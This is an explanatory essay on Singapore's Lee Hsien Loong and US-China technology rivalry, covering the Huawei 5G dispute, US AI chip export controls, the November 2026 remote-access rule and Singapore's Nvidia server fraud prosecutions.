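# Lee Hsien Loong on US-China technology rivalry and what it means for AI

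## Why US-China technology controls matter to Singapore

Lee Hsien Loong was Prime Minister of Singapore from August 2004 to May 2024 and has been Senior Minister since. During that time the United States began to restrict China's access to advanced technology, first in telecommunications equipment and then in computer chips. Lee has argued that the United States cannot stop China's technological rise, that splitting the world's technology in two would leave everyone poorer and less safe, and that small states should not have to choose between the two powers. He has said much about technology rivalry in general but relatively little about artificial intelligence (AI), the main target of the newest US restrictions.

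Lee spoke as head of government until May 2024. He has since been a senior member of his successor Lawrence Wong's cabinet, without the final say, so his later remarks carry less weight as statements of government policy. When Washington tightened its rules on AI chips in 2026, Wong and his ministers gave Singapore's response, which is evidence of government policy rather than of Lee's own opinion. Lee's remarks from the same period are broader. In January 2026, he described the United States as a security partner and a source of investment for Asia, and China as a "major and growing" economic partner, but did not say what the countries in between should do (Prime Minister's Office, *SM Lee Hsien Loong at the Regional Outlook Forum 2026 Opening Remarks*, 2026). He mentioned AI once, saying that the American AI boom had helped other economies.

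### Singapore's exposure

Singapore's trade is about three times its gross domestic product (GDP), Deputy Prime Minister Gan Kim Yong said in April 2026 (Ministry of Trade and Industry, *Gan Kim Yong's Fireside Chat at the Semafor World Economy Conference*, 2026). The ratio can be this high because trade figures count the full price of goods that cross the border, while GDP counts only the value added in the country. If a Singapore company imports a server for $1 million and re-exports it for $1.05 million, trade rises by $2.05 million and GDP by about $50,000. A foreign rule about where goods may go next can therefore hurt Singapore even when the goods are only passing through.

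China is Singapore's largest trading partner, while the United States is its largest foreign investor and supplies the designs and software for the most advanced chips. Josephine Teo, the minister for digital development, said about 6,000 US companies operate in Singapore, according to AsiaOne's *Singapore engaging US, businesses after new AI chip controls* (2026). The moderator of Gan's April talk recalled an office block in the business district that houses both Microsoft and ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, and said nobody would see that in the United States.

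Singapore also makes chips. Foreign companies run factories there, and in the early 2020s the government put the country's share of world output at roughly a tenth. For AI chips, though, its larger role is commercial. The Ministry of Trade and Industry's *Press statement on whether DeepSeek gained access to US export-controlled chips* (2025) acknowledged that Nvidia, the US company that dominates the design of AI chips, attributed about 22% of its revenue in one quarter to Singapore. But Nvidia called its shipments to Singapore "insignificant" in its own filing, and a minister told Parliament that products physically delivered there came to less than 1% of the company's revenue, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026). Large foreign customers place and pay for orders through their Singapore offices and take delivery elsewhere. Many of Nvidia's orders and invoices therefore pass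 through Singapore, and the criminal case described below is about paperwork of this kind.

Singapore is short of land and clean power, so it has placed some of its data centre capacity in Johor, Malaysia, and on the Indonesian island of Batam. Gan said, "we operate as one system". A US restriction on Malaysia or Indonesia therefore also affects Singapore's computing.

### Export controls, decoupling and bifurcation

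Export controls are government rules that ban or require a license for the sale of listed goods, software or know-how to certain countries or buyers. Decoupling is the broader, deliberate cutting of trade, investment and technology links between two economies, here the United States and China. Bifurcation is the result if decoupling goes far enough that there are two separate technology systems and other countries are pressed to use one or the other. A government can impose export controls for years without wanting decoupling or bifurcation, and much of the dispute over US policy is about whether the controls would lead to them anyway.

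An imaginary Singapore-owned company that sells an AI service illustrates the differences. It buys US-designed AI chips, the advanced processors that train and run large models. It uses them to run a Chinese open-weight model, meaning the developer has published the trained parameters for anyone to download. It has customers in both the United States and China.

Export controls, as they stood in late November 2026, would first affect the company's chip orders. Its supplier would need a US licence to ship to it because it is in Singapore and has no American parent. The company could rent computing power to its Chinese customers up to a limit, above which it would need a licence. On a plain reading, the rules don't restrict its use of the Chinese model, because it downloads the model and supplies no computing power to the developer. It would keep its American customers.

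Suppose the two governments decoupled further. Washington bars American companies from buying services built on Chinese models, and Beijing bars Chinese companies from buying services that run on American chips. Neither ban would target Singapore, and the company could still buy the chips and download the model. But it could no longer sell a service that used both to customers in either country. It would have to build one product with an American model for American customers and another that runs on Chinese hardware for Chinese customers.

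Under bifurcation, the company could not keep even the two products. American suppliers would sell chips only to companies with no Chinese models or Chinese customers, and suppliers on the Chinese side would set the same condition in reverse. The company would have to choose sides, meaning it would align with one power in a way that cuts it off from business or technology from the other. The export controls in this example are real, but the rest is hypothetical.

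### How a US rule binds a company in Singapore

American export controls bind companies in Singapore even though Singapore does not enforce them, because US law continues to apply to controlled products whoever owns them.

Nvidia designs the chip in California, a factory in Taiwan makes it, and another company builds it into a server. Under the US foreign direct product rule, certain goods made abroad fall under US jurisdiction if particular American technology or software, or equipment derived from it, went into making them. For advanced computing chips, the rule applies worldwide, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Many foreign-made products are exempt from the rules if their share of American content is small enough, but the newest control on data centres has no such exemption.

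The United States has restricted the sale of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department's export-control agency, added a licence requirement for Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. The agency cited a higher-than-normal risk of diversion, in which chips sold to a permitted buyer end up with a forbidden one. Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the seller files certain reports. Garekar (2026), in *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports*, described the effect as a two-tier market, with strict licensing for local operators and exemptions for Amazon, Microsoft and Google.

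The obligation continues after delivery. US law can require a licence if the Singapore buyer sells the server on to Malaysia (a re-export), sells it to another buyer in Singapore (an in-country transfer) or changes how it is used. According to Morrison Foerster, the duty falls on whoever holds the equipment at that point, even if they took no part in the original sale.

The change of use that most worried Washington was remote access, in which a Chinese company rents chips abroad that it could not lawfully import. Garekar reported that until November 2026 it was not illegal for data centres in South-east Asia to sell computing power to Alibaba, ByteDance or Tencent, though Morrison Foerster calls what the agency now asserts about the legal status of some earlier arrangements "contestable". The new rule requires a licence once a data centre anywhere provides "significant" computing power to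 companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or other places under a US arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip when it came out in 2022, rates at about 15,800, so roughly 760 of them reach the threshold. Sites that share work as one network are counted together, which matters for operators with linked halls in Singapore, Johor and Batam. Recommendation systems for online shops and social media are exempt. Data centres that already served such clients above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence.

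To enforce its controls on companies abroad, Washington relies first on sellers, who must ask who the buyer is, who owns it and where the equipment will go. US officials also visit buyers abroad, with consent, to check that the goods are at the declared location. Washington can also cut off supply through the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations to which US technology may not be sold without a licence. On 23 November 2026 the department moved to add Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company that had bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips, along with six related firms. The reporter Wong Pei Ting (2026) explained in *S’pore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues* that licence applications for listed companies are likely to fail. Under the November rule, countries that tolerate evasion could also face import restrictions,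 new licence requirements or a lower standing in the US control system.

The US has leverage because companies that need the next generation of American chips have to comply with its controls. A company with a good alternative supplier has much less reason to comply.

### The Nvidia server case

Singapore's own enforcement became a public issue in early 2025. In January the Chinese AI company DeepSeek released a model that wiped about US$1 trillion off American technology shares, and US lawmakers asked whether the company had obtained restricted chips through Singapore. Nvidia said there was no reason to believe so. On 26 February police raided several premises and arrested three men. On 3 March the home affairs and law minister, K. Shanmugam, said that the case had begun with an anonymous tip-off, that no foreign government had supplied the information, and that the case was unrelated to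 the speculation about US export controls (Ministry of Home Affairs, *Transcript of media conference with Mr K Shanmugam*, 2025).

The servers, from the American suppliers Dell and Super Micro, had gone to companies in Singapore and then on to Malaysia. Investigators believed the servers probably contained chips subject to US export controls, and did not know whether Malaysia was the final destination. Prosecutors charged the three men with fraud by false representation, which carries up to 20 years in prison.

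*Nvidia chips case* (Chua, 2026) describes the charges as of July 2026. Three executives of the Aperia Group, a local technology business, are accused of conspiring between November 2023 and February 2025 to tell Dell, Super Micro and the Taiwanese maker Asus, falsely, that an Aperia company would use the servers itself. They are Alan Wei, the chief executive, Aaron Woon, the head of sales, and Jenny Lim, the chief financial officer. A fourth defendant, Li Ming, allegedly posed as an employee of a company named Luxuriate Your Life and told Super Micro that the company would hold the servers and lease them out. Prosecutors also charged the Aperia executives with money laundering. Lim and Woon each face one such charge over about S$1.2 million received in personal bank accounts, part of it alleged to be the proceeds of crime. Police froze a bungalow worth about S$55 million and seized about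 S$1 million in bank funds.

On 13 November 2026 prosecutors brought 41 money-laundering charges against a fifth person in the case, Shi Bingzhe. The charges concern 917 servers that two companies linked to Shi allegedly acquired from Aperia International in 41 transactions. This brought the total in the case to five people and six companies, AsiaOne reported. The charges are still allegations.

The government's policy explains why these are fraud cases and not smuggling cases. Singapore "does not enforce unilateral export controls imposed by other countries", according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026), but it expects companies to take such controls into account and does not condone fraud or dishonesty to get around them. Shanmugam made a narrower legal point in March 2025, when he said that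 anyone in Singapore who lied about where the servers would end up had committed an offence under Singapore law, as Singapore Law Watch's *New charges for 3 men allegedly linked to servers* records. On this reasoning, a buyer who told the truth and then shipped the servers to China would break American law without committing fraud in Singapore. In practice, an honest buyer would seldom get the servers, because the supplier could not lawfully sell them for that purpose. Singapore's fraud law therefore has some of the effect of an export control, even though Singapore does not formally enforce the American one.

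The weakness of this approach is that investigators need evidence from abroad, which has been hard to get in the Megaspeed inquiry that Singapore opened in February 2025. Ang (2026), in *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*, reported allegations that the company had channelled more than US$7.5 billion of Nvidia chip shipments to Chinese firms, which Megaspeed denies. The Ministry of Home Affairs said that Super Micro had cooperated little and that repeated requests to the US Justice Department and the FBI had brought limited help. In February 2026 police concluded that they had too little evidence to show that Alice Huang, Megaspeed's former chief executive, had committed offences over the suspect declarations. They gave her a stern warning for knowingly supplying inaccurate information and barred her from returning to Singapore. Inquiries into Megaspeed and six other people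 continue, though none of the six has been in Singapore since the investigation began.

Prime Minister Wong restated the policy on 24 November 2026, the day after Washington acted against Megaspeed. "We do not enforce America's export controls," he said, but he added that Singapore did not want companies to use it to get around them. The two governments were working on information sharing and on a way for the United States to enforce the controls itself, Wong Pei Ting reported. A week earlier, they had agreed to follow up on arrangements for Singapore's continued "trusted access" to advanced American technology, according to CNA's *Singapore, US agree to follow up on arrangements* (2026).

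## Huawei and the Shangri-La speech, 2019 to 2021

In 2019 the technology in dispute was telephone networks. The United States accused Huawei, a Chinese company and the largest seller of network equipment, of helping Beijing to spy, and wanted other countries to keep it out of their fifth-generation (5G) mobile networks. In May the eleventh round of US-China trade talks ended without agreement, and each side raised tariffs on the other's goods. The US Commerce Department also put Huawei on the Entity List, as *Singapore says global rules could change with China's rise* recounts. On 31 May China said it was drawing up its own list of "unreliable" foreign companies and individuals, according to PBS's *Defense chief calls out China on tech theft, South China Sea*.

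That evening Lee opened the Shangri-La Dialogue, an annual gathering of Asian and Western defence ministers in Singapore. His audience included Patrick Shanahan, the acting US defence secretary, and General Wei Fenghe, the first Chinese defence minister to attend since 2011. The official text, *PM Lee Hsien Loong at the IISS Shangri-La Dialogue 2019* (2019), sets out most of the argument that Lee repeated over the next two years.

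### The argument of the keynote

Lee began with China's growth. Output per head had risen more than 25-fold in real terms in the forty years since China began to open its economy. He said other countries had to accept that China would continue to grow, and that it was "neither possible nor wise for them to prevent this from happening". He counted developing its own advanced technologies among China's legitimate ambitions, and his two examples were "infocomms and artificial intelligence". He mentioned AI only once more in the speech, when he reported a growing American belief that China was overtaking the United States in it "through underhand means". He did not mention AI chips or say how anyone should govern AI.

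Lee argued for "not possible" by comparing China with the Soviet Union. The Soviet bloc had inefficient planned economies and almost no trade outside its own camp, yet it took 40 years for military spending to bring it down. Lee thought it "highly improbable" that China's economy would collapse the same way. He argued for "not wise" on the grounds that a closed, failing China would have exported its problems, perhaps including armed revolution. He retold an exchange in which President Jimmy Carter asked Deng Xiaoping to let more Chinese emigrate, and Deng asked whether Carter wanted ten, twenty or thirty million of them.

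Both arguments seem persuasive about the Chinese economy as a whole, but they apply much less to a narrower policy. An American official could agree that China will not collapse, and that nobody should want it to, and still think it possible to keep one technology out of China's hands for some years. The later chip controls were a narrower policy of this kind, and the 2019 speech does not help establish whether they slowed China's AI.

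Lee also told the Chinese in the room that the United States was neither declining nor withdrawing. He called it "still by far the strongest country in the world" and said China would need many years to equal it, although China might be level or ahead in some fields. Lee thought even a long period of tension short of war would be "extremely damaging", because a confrontation has no obvious end if neither power can bring the other down.

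He said the cause was a "mutual lack of strategic trust". He did not formally define the term, but the speech makes it fairly clear that he meant each power's confidence that the other is not trying to bring it down or hold it back. Lee said that competent negotiators could settle the trade dispute if both sides treated it purely as a trade dispute, but not if either side used trade rules to keep the other down or believed the other was doing so. The dispute would then spread to investment, technology and contacts between people, because each side would see every move by the other as a challenge and respond to it.

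The second of those conditions matters most for technology policy, because it requires no hostile intent. Washington might restrict a Chinese company for purely defensive reasons, and the spiral would still start if Beijing read the restriction as containment. Lee cited evidence from both countries that trust was already low. American strategy documents called China a "revisionist power", and American businesses, once China's strongest supporters in Washington, had soured on it. Chinese television was showing old films about the Korean War, and a "US trade war song" was circulating online. Events that week also fitted his description. China announced its list of unreliable companies about two weeks after Washington listed Huawei, and the next day it opened an investigation into the American courier FedEx, as a Bloomberg report carried by TechCentral noted. But governments also retaliate as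 a bargaining tactic, so the sequence does not prove Lee's account.

Lee said the world would lose more than "a percentage point or two of world GDP". The larger loss would be the benefits of global markets and production chains, along with the shared knowledge and breakthroughs "that enable all countries to progress faster together". He did not estimate this larger loss, which would be hard to do because it consists mainly of discoveries that nobody makes.

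Lee also argued that no one could divide Asia cleanly. China, he said, was the largest trading partner of all of America's Asian allies and many of its friends, including Singapore. These countries wanted security and economic ties with the United States while their business with China grew. He concluded that it was impossible to build equivalents of NATO and the Warsaw Pact "with a hard line drawn through Asia". His argument is strong for military alliances and trade in general but weaker for a single technology, because a country can sell China iron ore and fruit and still buy its phone network from someone else. In its campaign against Huawei, the United States asked countries to do roughly that.

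Finally, Lee said the world needed new rules for trade, intellectual property, cybersecurity and social media, and that China would expect a say because others had written the existing rules without it. He called this "an entirely reasonable expectation". He said China should also have a fitting role in the International Monetary Fund, the World Bank and the World Trade Organization (WTO). "If China cannot do so, it will create its own alternatives," he said. His prediction was about those economic institutions. Later readers who apply it to the AI governance body that China has since promoted are making an inference, which depends on whether anyone had in fact excluded China from AI rule-making.

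### What Lee asked of China and of small states

Lee also made demands of China in the speech. China's share of world merchandise trade had grown from 4% when it joined the WTO in 2001 to 11.8% by 2019. Lee said the concessions it had negotiated as a smaller economy were "no longer politically wearable for other countries", and he wanted more reciprocity. He said American companies felt that China systematically disadvantaged foreign businesses while Chinese ones operated freely in the United States, and that the Chinese had not fully appreciated how serious the loss of these companies' goodwill was. He asked for restraint in the South China Sea, where China's claims overlap with those of several neighbours, and for disputes there to be settled by diplomacy under international law. He also said the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of infrastructure lending and construction abroad,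 "must not turn the region into a closed bloc".

Lee still thought the United States had "the most difficult adjustment to make", and listeners disagreed about which country he had criticised more. Richard McGregor, of the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, was struck by how critical of China the speech sounded as he listened to it. The Americans he spoke to afterwards thought Lee had unfairly singled out the United States, and after rereading the text McGregor leaned towards their view. In his account, the Americans believed Lee had not grasped that an old bargain, in which Washington provided security while its partners grew rich alongside China, no longer worked for Washington. Their objection has some force, because Lee described in detail how American opinion had changed but treated the change mostly as a danger to manage, and spent little time on whether the grievances justified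 a change of policy.

Lee proposed a modest programme for small states. They could "do little to influence the big powers", he said, but they could build agreements among themselves and take a collective position on trade, security or technology. Global deals had become impractical because all 164 WTO members had to consent. Smaller groups could move first and let others join later, as eleven countries had done when they went ahead with the Trans-Pacific Partnership after the United States withdrew.

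Lee gave an example from technology on 26 June in *PM Lee Hsien Loong at the Smart Nation Summit Closing Dialogue* (2019). Singapore was negotiating a digital economy agreement with New Zealand and Chile that would cover data standards, privacy and newer matters, including rules for AI. Lee pointed out that the Trans-Pacific Partnership had also begun with a few small, distant countries. This was one of the few times in these years that he connected AI with international rules. The example shows how a small state can help to write rules early, though an agreement among three small economies could not by itself restrain either big power.

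Asked how small countries could avoid taking sides, Lee said they should try to keep good relations with both powers, but that they could avoid choosing only if nobody pressed them to. Once countries begin to draw lines, he said, everyone wants to know, "Are you my friend or not my friend?" At the close of the conference, Singapore's defence minister, Ng Eng Hen, warned of parallel blocs and called it the ultimate loser's game for the two powers to force countries to choose sides on trade, technology and security (Dobell 2019, *ASEAN frets about rules and order*).

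### The Huawei answer and the American reply

Shawn Ho, a researcher at Singapore's S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies (RSIS), asked whether Lee shared Malaysian prime minister Mahathir Mohamad's view of Huawei, according to RSIS's *Singapore Needs Secure 5G network, But Every System Will Have Vulnerabilities* (2019). Mahathir had said a day earlier that Malaysia would use Huawei's technology as much as it could. He conceded that Huawei might do some spying, "but what is there to spy in Malaysia?", as quoted by The Borneo Post (2019).

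Lee did not go along with this. He said Singapore had not chosen its 5G equipment or suppliers and was consulting industry and friendly regulators. Pathak's *China, US must avert conflict or fallout will be damaging* (2019), a collection of Straits Times reports from the conference, contains the rest of his answer. He said security and resilience would count in the decision, along with performance, cost, reliability and a diversity of vendors. He also said it was "quite unrealistic" to expect complete security from any telecommunications system, and that every system had vulnerabilities, whoever sold it.

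He then said that trust was the more fundamental issue. "I need to have trust in order to use the system," he said, and he could not do business with a supplier he suspected of abusing it. But he said acting on suspicion had grave consequences. If one country distrusts another's system, the other will distrust its system in return, and the distrust spreads to chips, software, firmware and eventually every link in the supply chain. The result, he said, is that "you are in your world and I am in my world". He thought such worlds would be less safe and less happy. His long-term remedy was rules under which countries could name and shame those who misbehaved, though he acknowledged that anonymity on the internet made this difficult. In the meantime, each country would have to make its own decision on 5G.

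Shanahan gave the American answer the next morning, without naming Lee. He said Huawei was "too close to the government" of China and that Chinese law required companies to share data. He called this "too much risk for the department," meaning the US Department of Defense. Arab News' *Huawei 'too close' to Chinese government to be trusted* also quoted his concern about how closely China integrates civilian business with its military. Wei said a day later that Huawei was a private company and that China opposed sanctions on private companies, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The 2019 Shangri La Dialogue* (2019).

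The Bloomberg report in TechCentral said that Lee had been "downplaying the threat posed by Huawei". That criticism is partly fair. His remark that every system has vulnerabilities is true, but it does not answer Shanahan's point about who could compel the supplier. A flaw in a Swedish company's equipment is a different risk from dependence on a supplier that must obey a rival government. An RSIS (2019) commentary from earlier that month had explained why inspection would not remove that risk. Huawei could add new code with each software update, so a cautious customer would have to examine the system again every time. Even if the system had no hidden entry points, Chinese intelligence officers could still ask Huawei for what they wanted.

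Singapore's officials took the technical risk more seriously than Lee's one remark suggests. According to the defence ministry (MINDEF, 2019), Ng had said in May that experts thought deliberately planted components "not so likely", but that they were hard to detect and that checking a single motherboard took a long time. Lee himself said that he could not do business with a supplier he suspected, though he never said whether he trusted Huawei. The charge that he played down the risk therefore fits one sentence of his answer but is rather unfair to the whole.

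Shanahan did not address Lee's warning about what would happen once many governments acted on their suspicions. The two positions are compatible, since it can be sensible for each country to exclude a supplier it has reason to distrust, even though those decisions can together produce the divided world Lee feared. Lee had no good way to stop this, because the rules he wanted would take years and the networks were already being planned. George Yeo, a former Singapore foreign minister, suggested a middle course in the South China Morning Post's *Huawei ban won't stop spy threat*. He proposed identifying exactly what is vulnerable in every telecom system, whoever supplies it, and protecting those parts. This would limit the damage from a hostile supplier but would not solve the problem of compulsion that Shanahan had raised.

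The American message on choosing sides was mixed. Shanahan said the United States "does not want any country in this region to have to choose" or to give up good economic relations with others. Defense News' *Shanahan* (2019) connected this remark with the fears Lee had voiced the evening before. A day later Andrea Thompson, a State Department official at the conference, told reporters that a country that wanted "a dirty network, an untrusted network" would face consequences. Washington was also threatening to withhold intelligence from partners that installed Huawei equipment, according to the South China Morning Post's *Singapore keeps options open on Huawei*. A government could keep its trade with China, but on 5G it faced something close to the choice Shanahan had said the United States did not want to force.

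### When Lee began to speak of two technologies

The idea that technology would split into separate worlds came up in the question session, as the end point of mistrust over networks. Lee did not predict such a split in the keynote, where he spoke more broadly and vaguely of a "more divided and troubled world" and of "rival spheres of influence".

The official transcript of the 26 June conference has a fuller version. The moderator, Dominic Barton, brought up the terms "economic iron curtain" and "splinter net" and asked what South-east Asia should make of them. Without adopting either phrase, Lee described a divide in which "you have your technology, I have my technology" and neither side shares, then asked, from Singapore's position, "And if I am in a third country, then what do I do?" He said carrying two phones would be the smallest problem. People would lose much of what they could achieve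 by working together on shared problems, and would also spend energy countering one another.

The idea dates from the middle of 2019, but the word "bifurcation" came later. It appears in press accounts of Lee's remarks to the Aspen Security Forum, an American policy conference, in August 2021.

### The 2020 essay and the Aspen forum

In June 2020, Lee made the argument to American readers in *The Endangered Asian Century*, an essay in Foreign Affairs. It opens with Deng's 1988 remark to India's prime minister doubting talk of a coming Asian century. Lee (2020) wrote that Asia had since prospered because American power had given it a favourable strategic setting, and that poor relations between the United States and China now put that at risk.

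The essay kept the 2019 claim that neither power would fall, but put more weight on cooperation between rivals. The South China Morning Post quoted Lee as writing that a confrontation was "unlikely to end as the Cold War did, in one country's peaceful collapse". *They face fundamental choices that will decide whether they will take path* (2020) reported that he called competition between big powers natural, but their capacity for cooperation "the true test of statecraft". Lee wrote that the two governments needed an arrangement to keep rivalry in some areas from damaging joint work in others, such as climate change, nuclear proliferation and infectious disease.

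He was also more explicit about why Singapore wanted the United States to stay. He said the American security presence "remains vital to the Asia-Pacific region", and that China could not take over that role in South-east Asia because its neighbours would always see its navy as a way to advance its maritime claims. This partly answers the Americans who had complained to McGregor. Lee was asking Washington to stay and to compete with China without trying to defeat it. *Singapore's prime minister has a message for the US* (Wemer, 2020) reports that in July he told the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, that he feared both the United States "colliding with China" and its deciding that it had no stake in the region.

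In 2019 Lee predicted that American hostility to China would outlast the next election, whoever won. This held at least for the first half-year of Joe Biden's presidency, when Washington was still pressing other countries to keep Huawei out of their 5G networks. At the Aspen forum on 3 August 2021, Lee credited Biden with a more "reliable and predictable" foreign policy, but said that hardened opinion constrained the new administration too, and that the trend towards worse relations would be hard to reverse.

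Lee's language had become sharper. "The reality is, neither side can put the other one down," he said, as The Japan Times reported, and he wondered whether Americans realised "what a formidable adversary they would be taking on". He thought each side misjudged the other, since some in Beijing believed the United States was in terminal decline. According to The Vibes' *Singapore PM warns US against hard line towards China* (2021), he said American policy had moved from healthy competition to the view that the country "must win, one way or another", and called the hard line potentially "very dangerous".

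Lee said there was a very fine line between treating China as a competitor and treating it as an adversary, and that crossing it would mean at least "greater bifurcation on things like technology", in The Japan Times' paraphrase. *'No good outcome' if US, China clash* (Zhao, 2021), a report in the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, also gave Lee's judgement that a bifurcation would be "very hard" for countries that wanted to keep their ties with both powers.

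## The US chip controls and Lee's response, 2022 to 2024

The Huawei measures targeted one company, but on 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted access to AI chips, and to the means of making them, for all of China. The Chinese government called the curbs political and arbitrary and warned that they would "further weaken" the global economy, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Singapore PM warns US chip curbs can have ‘wide ramifications’*.

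### What the October 2022 rules restricted

Sellers now needed a licence to send China any chip that had a processing score of at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. The department would normally refuse the licence. The score uses the same kind of scale as the November 2026 data centre rule. Nvidia's A100, then the standard chip for training AI models, performs about 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives it a score of 4,992, and it exchanges data at exactly 600 gigabytes a second. The department seems to have set both thresholds to cover the A100.

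The two thresholds reflect how developers train large models. Training adjusts billions of numbers in a model by running enormous amounts of text through it, which would take a single chip centuries. Developers split the work among thousands of chips, which must constantly exchange results. A chip that calculates quickly but communicates slowly is idle much of the time.

The rules also covered chip-making equipment, because a ban on chips alone would have pushed China to make its own. Suppliers needed a licence to equip Chinese factories that made processors at the 14- or 16-nanometre generation or finer, or memory chips beyond set levels. American citizens, permanent residents and companies also needed a licence to help such a factory, even if no American product was involved. Within days, several equipment makers pulled their American staff out of Chinese plants.

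The Commerce Department said it imposed the controls because China was using advanced chips and supercomputers to develop weapons (including weapons of mass destruction), speed up military planning and carry out human rights abuses. The same chips can train chatbots and simulate warheads, and American officials did not think a civilian buyer in China could refuse to share them with the army. Three weeks before the controls, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, had given a broader reason. He said the United States used to aim to stay a couple of generations ahead in such technologies, and now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible". Lee's objection applies mostly to this aim of keeping China behind, rather than to keeping chips out of weapons laboratories.

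### What Lee said in Canberra

On 18 October 2022, Lee was in Canberra with Anthony Albanese, the Australian prime minister, when a Bloomberg reporter asked whether the US chip decision would accelerate decoupling. Lee called decoupling "a worry". He said national security concerns were real and each government had to judge how widely or narrowly to define them. According to the Prime Minister of Australia's transcript, *Press Conference*, he called the American move "a very serious one" and said he was sure Washington had considered it carefully, but that it could have "very wide ramifications". He worried that "valid national security considerations may trigger further consequences", and that countries might end up cooperating less on economic matters, depending less on one another, trusting one another less and perhaps living in "a less stable world".

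The Singapore Prime Minister's Office transcript, *PM Lee Hsien Loong at the Joint Press Conference* (2022), has "a serious one", without "very". Press reports agree with the Australian version, so Lee probably said "very".

Lim's *US chip action against China may have 'wide ramifications' for the world* opens with the claim that the restrictions may have rested on valid security considerations. Lee's wording was a little more guarded. He said valid considerations can have bad consequences, without saying whether these rules were justified or drawn too widely. He did not ask Washington to withdraw them, and he did not mention AI. Later in the press conference he said countries could aim for resilience but not self-sufficiency, because "we are too interdependent". Albanese put more weight on being able to make things at home.

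### From less cooperation to a less stable world

Lee gave his four effects as a list, but in that order each can be read as leading to the next. Lost business makes the two economies less dependent on each other, which gives each country less reason to trust the other or avoid a fight.

The rules certainly reduced cooperation in chips, as they were meant to, but their effect on trade as a whole is harder to see. Lee (2023), in *Transcript of speech by PM Lee Hsien Loong at the Boao Forum*, pointed out that US-China trade in goods had reached a record of nearly US$700 billion in 2022, despite the tensions. The chip rules were in force for less than three months of that year, so the record is little evidence of their effect. The total fell to about US$575 billion in 2023, according to the US Census Bureau, but tariffs and companies' decisions to move suppliers out of China probably account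 for more of the fall than chips do. The two countries had disagreed over high-technology sales for much longer. Lee told Mothership (2024) about a meeting early in his term at which an American official complained of the trade imbalance and the Chinese premier answered that China would like to buy more high-tech American products.

Less direct trade does not always mean less interdependence. The National Climate Change Secretariat's *Lecture by Singapore's Ambassador for Climate Action* put world trade in goods and services at a record of more than US$35 trillion in 2025, and suggested that much apparent decoupling may be trade re-routed through third countries. An American who buys a laptop made in Vietnam from Chinese parts still depends on China. The separation is more real in AI chips, and the US and Chinese governments have both pursued it. In September 2025 the Financial Times reported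 that China's internet regulator had told the country's largest technology companies to stop buying a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market.

Lee's later remarks suggest that economic interdependence and trust affect each other. In March 2023 he told Chinese state television that good economic ties give countries more incentive to settle their other problems, but also that it is much easier to persuade people of a win-win deal when political relations are good (Prime Minister's Office Singapore, *PM Lee Hsien Loong's Interview with CCTV-13 for Leaders' Talk* (2023)). A month later he told Parliament that countries were in a "vicious circle" of trade and hostility (Daily Express, *Three simultaneous crises posing ‘changes and shocks’ for Singapore* (2023)). In October he treated distrust as the starting point, as he had in 2019, and said that each power's precautions create "further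 doubts and suspicions, and counter reactions" (Prime Minister's Office Singapore, *PM Lee Hsien Loong's Closing Dialogue at the Asia Future Summit 2023* (2023)).

Distrust seems to have led to the US chip controls, which then created more distrust. In 2023 China barred products made by Micron, an American memory chip maker, from its critical infrastructure. It also began requiring licenses to export gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips. If distrust came first, dropping the controls would not by itself restore trust, and Lee never claimed that it would.

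The last step in Lee's argument, that less trust makes the world less stable, has the least evidence. Biden and Xi Jinping met in Bali a month after the rules came out, and in November 2024 they agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The sharpest test came in October 2025, when China announced broad controls on rare earths, which American factories need, and President Trump threatened an extra 100% tariff. The two governments reached a truce within three weeks. A supporter of Lee could say that mutual dependence made both sides back down, though an American hawk could answer that dependence on Chinese rare earths gave Beijing its leverage.

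### Is interdependence in chips itself a danger?

The hawk's answer is also the best reply to the Canberra remarks, in which Lee treated interdependence as a steadying force. That is plausible for cars and soybeans, where each side loses money if trade stops. But if the traded good strengthens the buyer's army, more trade makes a war more dangerous as well as more expensive to start. The seller also cannot undo past sales by stopping new ones, because after ten years of buying chips, an opponent has already used them to train its models and design its weapons.

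Lee had already accepted that security concerns are real and that each government decides how widely to define them, so he could not object to export controls in principle. He could only argue about their side effects. That is still a serious argument, because a justified control can provoke a reaction that does more harm than the control does good.

But Lee offered no test for when controls are too broad, which is what the two sides disagree about. The 2022 rules look very broad if AI chips are mainly a commercial product with some military uses, but they look narrow, and the later loopholes careless, if AI will decide which country has the stronger military. Lee did not say which he believed. Sullivan's wish for the largest possible lead somewhat supports Lee's case, because a Chinese official who read it would struggle to believe that Washington wanted only to keep chips out of weapons.

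### Ground rules, 2022 and 2023

Lee's remedy was rules that both powers would accept. At a summit of Asia-Pacific economies in Bangkok in November 2022, he said the alternative was "the law of the jungle", and that countries should keep to the existing rules until they agreed on new ones. Petir's *Rules, communication vital for trade relationships* (2022), from the ruling party's website, gives his example of governments accusing each other of unfair subsidies that distort the market, when nobody has agreed what a fair subsidy would be. Without a common standard, he said, "what I do is fair, what you do is unfair".

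Lee took the same message to China in the spring. At the Boao Forum on 30 March 2023, with Premier Li Qiang in the audience, he said the "bifurcation in technological and economic systems is deepening", at a huge economic cost, and would make rivalries worse. He listed "emerging and critical technologies" among the issues that divided the two powers, and advised keeping Asia open, with many overlapping trade groups. At the end of the trip, in Beijing, he called for new ground rules so that global trade could continue without decoupling, according to The Star's *Divided world needs new ground rules so that global trade can continue*. According to a speech to legislators published by RSIS (2023), he said in China that the world faced a "basic paradigm change" and had to be aware of what decoupling would cost.

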